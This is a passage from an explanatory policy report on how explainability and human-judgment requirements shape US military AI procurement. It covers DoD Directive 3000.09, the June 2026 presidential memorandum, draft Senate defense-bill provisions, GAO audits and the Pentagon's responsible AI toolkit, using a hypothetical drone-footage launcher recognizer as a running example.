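# How explainability requirements shape military AI procurement in the United States and China

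## What does it mean to require that a military AI system be explainable?

Explainability is the degree to which a person can obtain reasons for an AI system's output that they can understand and check. Military researchers led much of the early work on it, according to *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024), and projects of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency made the field widely known. Both the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, now buy AI systems that find targets and advise commanders. Defense institutions in both countries say that people must be able to understand, trust and overrule such systems. These requirements may hold back systems that fail them, but they may also make it easier to defend deployments that would have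 gone ahead anyway. The American record is far more public than the Chinese one, so the weight of any claim about the PLA depends on whether its source is an official text, a purchase notice, an officer's journal article or a foreign analyst's interpretation.

In a hypothetical case, an image recognizer (a program that labels objects in pictures) analyzes drone footage of a wooded valley and marks one vehicle as a missile launcher. A box appears around the vehicle on an officer's screen, with "90 percent" beside it. The officer must approve or reject the vehicle as a target. Hesitating may give a launcher time to fire, but approving the target may kill the driver if the vehicle is a logging truck.

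### Explainability and its neighbors

The recognizer is explainable to this officer if it gives reasons the officer can check, for example that it based the label on a long tube above the cab. If the tube turns out to be a tree trunk, the officer has grounds to reject the label.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how developers built a system, what data it used and how it produced an output. It matters most if the strike goes wrong and someone has to establish which version of the recognizer was running, which images its developers trained it on and who approved the target. Predictability is the ability to foresee what a system will do in given conditions. An officer who knows that the recognizer tends to mislabel trucks in snow can partly predict its behavior, even without knowing why it makes that mistake. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework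 from the US standards agency NIST, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Wood gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and usually contain no AI. A crew that can predict when such a missile will work has little need for an explanation of its behavior. A system may also come with clear explanations and still be wrong most of the time. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), also a NIST publication, separates decision accuracy (whether the answer is right) from explanation accuracy (whether the stated reason is the one that produced the answer). The officer could see a correct label with an inaccurate explanation, or a wrong label with an accurate one.

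Official and academic sources define explainability and related terms differently. NIST uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) puts much of this under traceability, in which it includes the user's understanding of how a result came about, and states that explanation techniques can provide this understanding only to a certain extent. These differences matter in contracts because a supplier who keeps good logs meets a traceability requirement under one definition but not under another.

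### Who needs the explanation

The recognizer's developers want to know why it confuses trucks with launchers so they can fix it. Wood argues that explainability mainly serves designers and troubleshooters like these, while users in the field depend more on training with a system until they can anticipate its mistakes. Testers need to know whether the recognizer finds launchers for the right reasons. If it has learned to respond to the desert sand around the launchers in its training images, it may do well on a desert test range but badly in a forest.

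The officer has perhaps a few seconds and needs grounds to accept or doubt this one label. The commander decides beforehand where and when officers may use the recognizer, and so needs a general account of its limits. Investigators work after the event and depend on records. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, members of Congress asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, Air Force Times reported. For lawyers, the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, as the law on attacks demands, if nobody can explain its outcome.

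*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some needed to be able to explain it to someone else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The sample is small, but 16 of the 18 had worked in more than one role. A procurement requirement that fixes one form of explanation for each job title would suit such people poorly.

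### Kinds of explanation

Several quite different things called explanations can appear on the officer's screen. One is a heatmap, which colors the regions of the image that weighed most in the label. Wood cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of a dog photograph with two heatmaps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", which look remarkably alike. Similarly, a bright patch over the tube on the vehicle could accompany either "missile launcher" or "logging truck". The patch shows the officer where the evidence is, but not why it favors one label over the other.

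The screen might instead show, say, the five training images most similar to the new one. If all five show launchers in open desert, seen from the side, the officer learns that the wooded valley is very different from anything in the training data.

A confidence score, like the 90 percent in the invented launcher case, does not explain the system's output, and it is easy to mistake for a success rate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), an article in Defense One, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a very similar US Air Force test of an experimental target recognizer. The program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at a slant. When it was given data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, with a confidence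 of 90 percent.

Language models can now give a system's reasons in prose. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists narrative explanations among the products that suppliers advertise for military decision support. An officer can quickly read a sentence such as "the vehicle carries a launch tube and stands near a known missile unit" and check the claim about location against a map. But if a separate recognizer labeled the vehicle and a language model wrote the sentence afterward, the sentence is a guess about why the recognizer chose that label. In the terms of Phillips and colleagues, it may be meaningful without being accurate. Simplified stand-in models have a related weakness. Engineers can fit a short decision tree to an opaque model's predictions, but Marijan (2025) cautions in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that the tree only approximates what happens inside the model.

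A system can also show the evidence behind its recommendations. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces that would give each recommendation a justification traceable to the data sources, so that a person can accept or reject the recommendation. For the launcher, the officer could open an intercepted radio signal and last week's photograph of the same clearing.

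Experiments have produced mixed results on whether any of these improves trust calibration, the matching of an operator's reliance to how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a targeting system may correctly identify lawful targets and still miss facts that bear on whether anyone should attack them. For example, a system may correctly label a vehicle as a launcher but miss that its crew is climbing out to surrender, and no explanation of the label would supply that fact. US policy asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which in military policy means the decision about the use of force that a policy reserves for a person.

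### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The recognizer in the launcher case is part of a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. A drone that attacked whatever the same recognizer labeled a launcher would be an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses much the same definition.

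Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call the risk from autonomous weapons direct, because a false identification leads to an attack unless something prevents it. The risk from decision support systems is indirect, because harm follows only if a person believes the false identification and acts on it. This difference affects what an explanation can do. Wood argues that when a weapon operates without human oversight, explanations are worthless during the mission because nobody is there to read them, though they can help engineers before and after it. With a decision support system, an explanation could change the outcome while a person is deciding whether to approve an attack.

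Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, also sets in at that moment. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias, together with the pressure for speed, can turn the officer into a passive approver. The decision-support system then works, in effect, as an autonomous weapon. Sometimes changing a system's mode is enough to make it autonomous. The US Patriot air-defense missile, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator engages the target and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system does.

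Rules nonetheless tend to follow the categories. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find that this duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but that it is less clear whether it covers decision-support software. The Pentagon has separate test guidance for AI-enabled systems (*DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025) and autonomous systems (*Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, 2025). Its directive on autonomous weapons covers weapon systems, so software that only advises may fall outside it. A strict rule on autonomous weapons might therefore not apply to the launcher recognizer until someone connects it to a weapon.

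### From policy to use

A requirement goes through several stages before it reaches the officer. In the Pentagon, instructions and manuals state what programs must do and guidebooks supply the detail, according to *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025). A program office, the team that runs a purchase, turns policy into a request for proposal (RFP), a public notice that states what the buyer wants and invites bids. The PLA's tender and purchase notices serve the same purpose. A contract follows, and then test and evaluation, the trials that show whether a system meets its requirements. The buyer then accepts the system and units begin to use it.

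A policy can require targeting software to be explainable without making clear what that means. Hoffman and colleagues observe that what researchers call explanation requirements are nowhere near instructions an engineer could build from, and prefer the word "desirements". In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) propose classifying what an application needs by the source, depth and scope of the explanation, then matching those needs to what machine-learning techniques can deliver. A request for proposals (RFP) that merely repeats the word "explainable" leaves those needs undefined. If the RFP omits the word, bidders have no reason to spend money on explainability, and adding it later is expensive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, advises program offices to stress explainability for operators early. It also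 recommends that operators work alongside developers from an early stage, since design changes cost more as development goes on.

The requirement can also weaken in the contract. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, prompts buyers to ask whether the acquisition requirements cover access for auditing the model, whether buyer and vendor have budgeted for a traceability matrix (a table that tracks model versions and their test results), and whether the system's report automatically includes the explanation. Firm commitments on all three would give a buyer leverage, but the toolkit presents them only as questions and attaches no consequence to answering "no".

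Hurried testers may then confirm only that a heatmap appears on the screen, even though the Pentagon's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test. To learn whether the heatmap helps officers reject more false launchers, they would need a separate trial comparing real operators who see it with those who don't. At acceptance, the buyer may waive the explainability requirement or accept a promise to meet it later. Once the system is in use, an update can replace the model that was tested, or the pace of operations may leave the officer no time to open the explanation.

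The requirement would be more likely to survive if it were written like a test specification. It might require trained officers, working at operational speed on footage from unfamiliar terrain, to catch a stated share of the objects that the recognizer mislabels as launchers.

### Constraint and legitimation

A requirement constrains deployment if it is binding and measurable, if someone outside the program checks whether the system meets it, if it has led to a refusal, a delay, a redesign or limits on use, and if it still applies once the system is in operation. In the launcher case, this could mean that an independent test team finds that the recognizer confuses launchers with logging trucks, and that the commander doesn't use it in wooded areas until its developers have fixed the problem.

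An explainability requirement legitimizes deployment if officials publicly cite it to justify a system but the program assesses its own compliance and has no recorded failures. Wood fears a similar effect inside the armed forces, where explainability could become a "check box" for permissibility and reduce the effort put into training people and machines together.

One requirement can both stop bad systems and build trust in good ones. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance framework meant to help the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks or undermining stakeholders' trust. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), aims to give "justified confidence" to stakeholders, including taxpayers and allies as well as warfighters. If a demanding test has stopped bad systems, officials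 may fairly cite it in defense of the good ones.

Explanations can also make a system more useful. CNAS notes that machine-learning systems may develop novel tactics that perform well but hinder later adoption if developers neglect the concerns of testers and operators. A buyer may ask for explanations because officers would otherwise not use the software. Such a requirement can change a design considerably without restricting how the system is used.

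Secrecy makes refusals and delays the hardest part of this test to check. Marijan expects military AI systems to remain highly classified and militaries to favor voluntary measures that give their own operators a general understanding of a system. Outsiders will seldom hear of a failed trial, so the lack of recorded refusals is weak evidence that none took place. The evidence is even weaker for the PLA, which publishes less about its programs than the Pentagon does.

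## What do US rules say about explanation and human judgment?

US rules on military AI contain much more about human judgment, testing and control than about explanation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "explainable" once, in a clause about whether staff can explain the technology. It does not require a program to give the officer in the launcher case a reason for the label on the screen. If the recognizer only recommends targets and is not part of a weapon, the directive probably does not apply to it.

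### The 2020 principles and the 2022 strategy

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles requiring the Pentagon's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reprints them. The principles cover the Pentagon's AI capabilities in general, so they apply to a program that sorts intelligence reports as well as to a missile.

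The principle called "traceable" comes closest to explainability. It requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how it is developed and operated. This understanding is to come partly from "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". The recognizer's program office would have to produce records of the design and the training images, and show that the relevant personnel understand the system. It would not have to show why the recognizer labeled a particular vehicle a launcher. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave the program to decide who needs to understand the system, and how well.

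The "governable" principle requires that a program be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Detection is harder to demonstrate than an off switch when software recommends targets, because a wrong label looks just like a right one. An officer who cannot check why the software chose a label may have no reason to switch it off until after a strike.

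The "reliable" principle calls for AI systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The Air Force's experimental recognizer shows why these limits on use matter, because it performed badly on data from an unfamiliar sensor.

The principles contain no thresholds. The Pentagon's plan for applying them, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, has six tenets, including warfighter trust and requirements validation. Directive 3000.09, issued seven months later, required AI in weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. It also directed the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them. This suggests that the Pentagon still lacked such requirements almost three years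 after it adopted the principles. It later tried to fill this gap with the responsible AI toolkit, which includes questions for buyers.

### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version took effect on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and partly for that reason found it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous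 weapons.

The directive's central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A program therefore has to show that its weapon allows this. The judgment may come well before an attack, when a commander decides where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target. Autonomous weapons by definition attack without further action by an operator, and the directive lays out how they can gain approval.

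The directive does not require a human operator always to be in the loop, but officials have described it as if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Pentagon official sought to reassure the public by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive also leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, notes that no formal or agreed definition exists. In practice, the right level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to act, while a commander planning a strike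 on a bridge may have days, and a single standard would suit neither. But when the standard changes with every weapon, testers have no minimum to hold a program to unless the program's own requirements set one.

Other clauses make the phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. They must also keep reviewing training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These duties fit Wood's view that users in the field depend more on training than on explanations. A program can meet all of these requirements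 with a model that produces no explanations for its outputs.

### Who must be able to understand the weapon

The stated purpose of the directive's requirements for operator interfaces is to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", provide "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The directive's example of an understandable interface is one that clearly indicates which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

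In the launcher case, this means the officer must be able to see whether an armed drone is waiting for approval or about to fire, and how to stop it. This information matters a great deal for weapons like the Patriot, which can switch between manual and automatic modes, but it does not help the officer decide whether the object above the cab is a launch tube or a tree trunk. A screen could meet all these requirements while showing only a box, a label and a mode indicator.

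The directive uses the word "explainable" in a separate list of design features. Hardware and software must have appropriate interfaces and appropriate safety and security mechanisms, and the underlying technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Because the technology must be explainable *by* these personnel, meeting the requirement depends on whether the Pentagon has people who can explain it. One engineer who could describe the recognizer's architecture and training data might be enough. The officer may also count as "relevant", but the directive names no roles.

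The clause also covers technologies and data sources but not outputs, so it is closer to traceability than to explainability. The directive ties these design features to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders, so how much a program must do depends on the stakes. Presumably a program must do more for a recognizer that directs missiles than for one that directs a radio jammer, but no clause sets a standard based on that difference.

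A determined program office could still cite the directive's clause when it insists on logs and some access to a model's data before signing a contract. Nobody can audit a model without both, and a vendor with a proprietary model may prefer to share neither.

### Testing, senior review and waivers

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, verify that any AI is robust, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After changes to a system, they must check that critical safety features still work. The testing section contains no measure of how often operators catch the system's mistakes or whether explanations help them do so.

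Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The Department of Defense specifies what these officials must verify at each stage, and the table lists the items most relevant to human judgment and explanation.

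| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface, doctrine and training allow them to exercise it |
| Operator interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and turn functions on or off |
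| Operator understanding | No separate item | Training and doctrine cover the functioning, capabilities and limits of the system's autonomy |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough |
| AI principles and strategy | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
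| Reasons for outputs | No separate item | No separate item |

The most demanding requirement on human judgment is a demonstration before fielding. A design document is not enough, and three officials outside the program must agree that the evidence is sufficient. There is no equivalent requirement for explainability, which reviewers would consider only indirectly, through the principle called "traceable". At the development stage, a plan for meeting that principle is enough.

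Many weapons do not need review by these officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, unless they have a mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". It also exempts certain non-lethal systems and several kinds of supervised defensive weapon that attack materiel, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. An armed drone that carried the launcher recognizer and waited for the officer's approval would be semi-autonomous. It would still have to meet the rules on design, interfaces and testing, but the program would only have to document why the drone needed no senior review.

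Because that exemption uses the word "intended," whether a weapon needs senior review may depend on how the Pentagon means to use it, as well as on what it can do. For example, Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon triggers a review, unless one of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal use applies. So does changing an approved weapon's algorithms or targets so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not settle how much retraining of a model counts as substantial.

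Any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver lifts the approval requirement and the checks in the table. As worded, it leaves in place the duties on design, interfaces, testing and legal review elsewhere in the directive, but it removes review by the people best placed to notice that a program has neglected them. The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require public disclosure.

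The 2023 revision created a working group to support the reviewers that included representatives from the testing and AI offices. Horowitz stressed at the time that approval requirements had not changed and that senior officials still made the final decision, Breaking Defense reported. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. The review is binding and done by people outside the program, which is one sign of a real constraint, but the public cannot tell whether it has ever blocked a weapon.

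### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". If the drone over the wooded valley carries only a camera, and the recognizer runs on a computer in a command post, both seem to fall outside it.

The boundary is less clear than the exclusion suggests. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or "prioritizing selected targets", provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. Decision-support systems perform the same functions. A target recognizer built into an armed drone has to meet the directive's rules on design and testing, but the same code may not have to if it runs on a laptop that sends coordinates to an artillery battery. The directive leaves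 the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, so whether its rules apply depends a good deal on how a program office classifies its product.

Much of the current military use of advanced AI is on the advisory side of this line. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) within an autonomous weapon. But NOTUS reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

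Several other rules apply to software that only recommends. The 2020 principles cover it, including their requirements for auditable data sources and the ability to deactivate the system. Anyone who orders or carries out a strike must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, even if software recommended the target. Since June 2026, a presidential memorandum has also required all AI in national security agencies to be reliable and controllable. None of these rules entitles the officer to an explanation of a recommendation, and none requires the software to go through senior review. The people who use targeting software therefore have firmer duties than its designers, whose duties are general.

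In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the decision to strike increasingly takes place in the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets.

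That change would still leave out the launcher recognizer, because an officer approves each target. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This wording is much broader and could close the scope gap by including systems that only recommend. They mainly want to help the United States field such software faster, with systematic evaluation.

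### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already ordered the department in January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today, that order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

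No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one, with its clauses on human judgment and testing unchanged. The Pentagon may have issued a revision internally, or may be late. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo with target dates for guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. The reported milestones do not include a revised directive.

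The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version might keep. It requires agencies to ensure AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The update must be consistent with that policy, so removing testing outright would be hard to reconcile with it. The memorandum gives human judgment less protection. It stresses the chain of command and commanders' accountability, but it does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or order the Pentagon to retain it.

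None of the memorandum's four new standards requires explanation. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which resembles the 2020 principle "governable". "Reliability" also has an obvious counterpart in the 2020 list, but the memorandum has no counterpart to the 2020 principle "traceable". A recognizer whose inner workings nobody understood could meet all four new standards if it performed well, followed its objectives and allowed operators to monitor and correct it.

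The memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, and "associated guidance". It does not cancel the 2020 principles by name, but it instructs agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it. It also calls for a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and for a classified annex. The governance policy could set rules for recommendation software that the directive does not cover. Any rules in the annex would not be public. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

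Commentators disagree about how large a change this is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Nguyen and Horowitz are less alarmed in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had tasked with the previous update, finds more continuity than change, but says everything depends on what the new directive contains and whether the administration does what it says. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. The text supports their view on testing and accountability, but offers much less support on whether anyone must understand why a system produced a given output.

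Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth on June 12. He argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that such incidents might cause the United States to lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries. Adversaries would then have a motive to cause such incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 to questions that included how the Pentagon would protect against friendly fire, brief allies and staff the work of preventing civilian harm. His first question covered "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", which are outside the scope of the directive he was asking about. He did not ask whether operators could check the reasons for those recommendations. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following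 week.

Just Security argues for a lighter revision that keeps the directive's structure and clarifies its definitions. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on the term "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which an operator may select as a whole. For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks might scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks, and whether the operator's original judgment still covers what it finds.

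The Just Security article is less persuasive when it suggests that the directive leaves open how broad a target group can be. The directive's glossary already excludes a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. The problem of the scattered formation remains, because it concerns how long a selection stays valid. The article also calls for the update to clarify where AI agents that plan and propose military action belong. This is the same scope gap, and better definitions of weapons alone would not close it.

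### The Senate's provisions

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, on June 10, 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's provisions regulating autonomous weapons largely follow a bill from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

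The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It goes further than the directive in specifying what this involves: operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe, and the people controlling it must receive adequate monitoring data. The draft would turn the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

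One item that bears directly on explanation would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For the launcher recognizer, the data might be the drone footage and the version of the model. The "logic" could mean an account of why the model chose the label, or only a log of its scores and thresholds. Even if the item requires the fuller account, the records would mainly help investigators after a strike, since it does not mention showing them to the officer beforehand. The item would still come closer to requiring reasons for individual outputs than anything in Directive 3000.09.

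The bill could also cover systems that the directive leaves out. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without incorporating appropriate levels of human judgment, and planning software need not be a weapon. Like the directive, though, the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would handle most of the enforcement and would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. As of June 2026, the latest date for which its status is confirmed, the bill had passed committee but had not reached the Senate floor. Its provisions would bind the Pentagon only if they were enacted.

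## Do the US requirements reach contracts and tests?

Little of what US policy says about understanding AI becomes a contract requirement for vendors. The Pentagon has written useful questions for buyers about explanations and operators' confidence, but program offices do not have to use them. The most relevant publicly reported solicitations call for tests of people working with AI but not for explanations. In 2026 the department put most of its contracting effort into other demands, chiefly fast model updates and the right to use a model for any lawful purpose.

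A vendor owes the buyer only what the contract lists. If the contract for the launcher recognizer specifies a detection rate and a delivery date, the vendor can fulfill it with a model whose labels nobody can explain. To prevent this, someone in the program office has to write the policy into the contract as a deliverable, a test or a condition of payment.

### The toolkit's questions for buyers

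The acquisition questions in the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit give program offices detailed help with this. Besides the items on audit access and records, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions about the people who will use the system. These cover whether the program has measured operational users' "justified confidence", whether the level is acceptable, and whether it could be higher. Others cover likely sources of human error, ways to evaluate operators, and money for user training and tests of human-machine teaming.

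To measure justified confidence, the program has to know how much officers rely on the recognizer and how often it is right on similar footage. A survey in which officers say they trust it covers only the first. The toolkit specifies no measurement method and no acceptable level. Its question about confidence also covers only how to raise it, although officers who trust a poor recognizer too much need to trust it less.

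Another question is whether the program has used tools for explainability, uncertainty quantification (estimates of how unsure a system is) or competence estimation (estimates of whether it can handle the case at hand) to reduce human error, and a follow-up is how the program checks that people understand these measures correctly. Such checks matter because confidence scores can mislead, as they did in the Air Force's recognizer test. A program could check with little effort by showing officers a hundred labels with their scores, asking how many labels they expect to be right, and comparing their answers with the actual number.

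None of these questions binds a program office. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reserves the word "guidance" for policy and procedure documents such as directives and instructions, and calls informal aids such as guidebooks and checklists "resources". The toolkit looks like a resource in this sense. A program manager can make any of its questions binding by writing the desired answer into a contract, but that is the manager's choice.

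### The missing acquisition guidance

GAO found in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. The department intended to write some but had no concrete plans or timeline. The Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own, although military officials told the auditors that such guidance would help. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write department-wide guidance and that each military department then write its own, drawing where appropriate on the practices of 13 private companies GAO had consulted. The Pentagon agreed with all four recommendations.

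The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, would have to write the guidance. Margaret Palmieri, then its deputy chief, expressed doubts at a RAND Corporation event, saying that the office was "not far along" and that she did not know "if we necessarily need to". In GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, she explains that the office did not want to over-centralize because the department is so large and diverse. She also described an unresolved choice between a core set of tools that the office asks people to use and criteria that developers "must meet in order to field AI".

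The choice between a common rule and optional tools largely decides whether explainability can constrain a vendor. Palmieri's worry about centralization is reasonable, since a sonar classifier and a planning assistant need different explanations. But a common rule could let each program choose its form of explanation and still require the program to specify and test it. If the tools are optional, the managers under the most pressure to deliver quickly decide whether to specify and test explanations at all.

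Progress since then has been slow. In its latest status entry, from May 2025, GAO lists the department-wide recommendation as "Open – Partially Addressed". The Pentagon had issued an AI adoption strategy in November 2023 and was reviewing a draft decision aid. The recommendations to the three military departments remained open, and all three departments were waiting for the CDAO to act first. Air Force officials expected to have guidance by January 2026. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer describes the Air Force's existing AI acquisition guidebook, developed with MIT, as the most structured process available to program managers in any service. Program offices adopt it inconsistently because it is informal.

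A second GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), shows more clearly what happens inside programs without common rules. Auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at every agency said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

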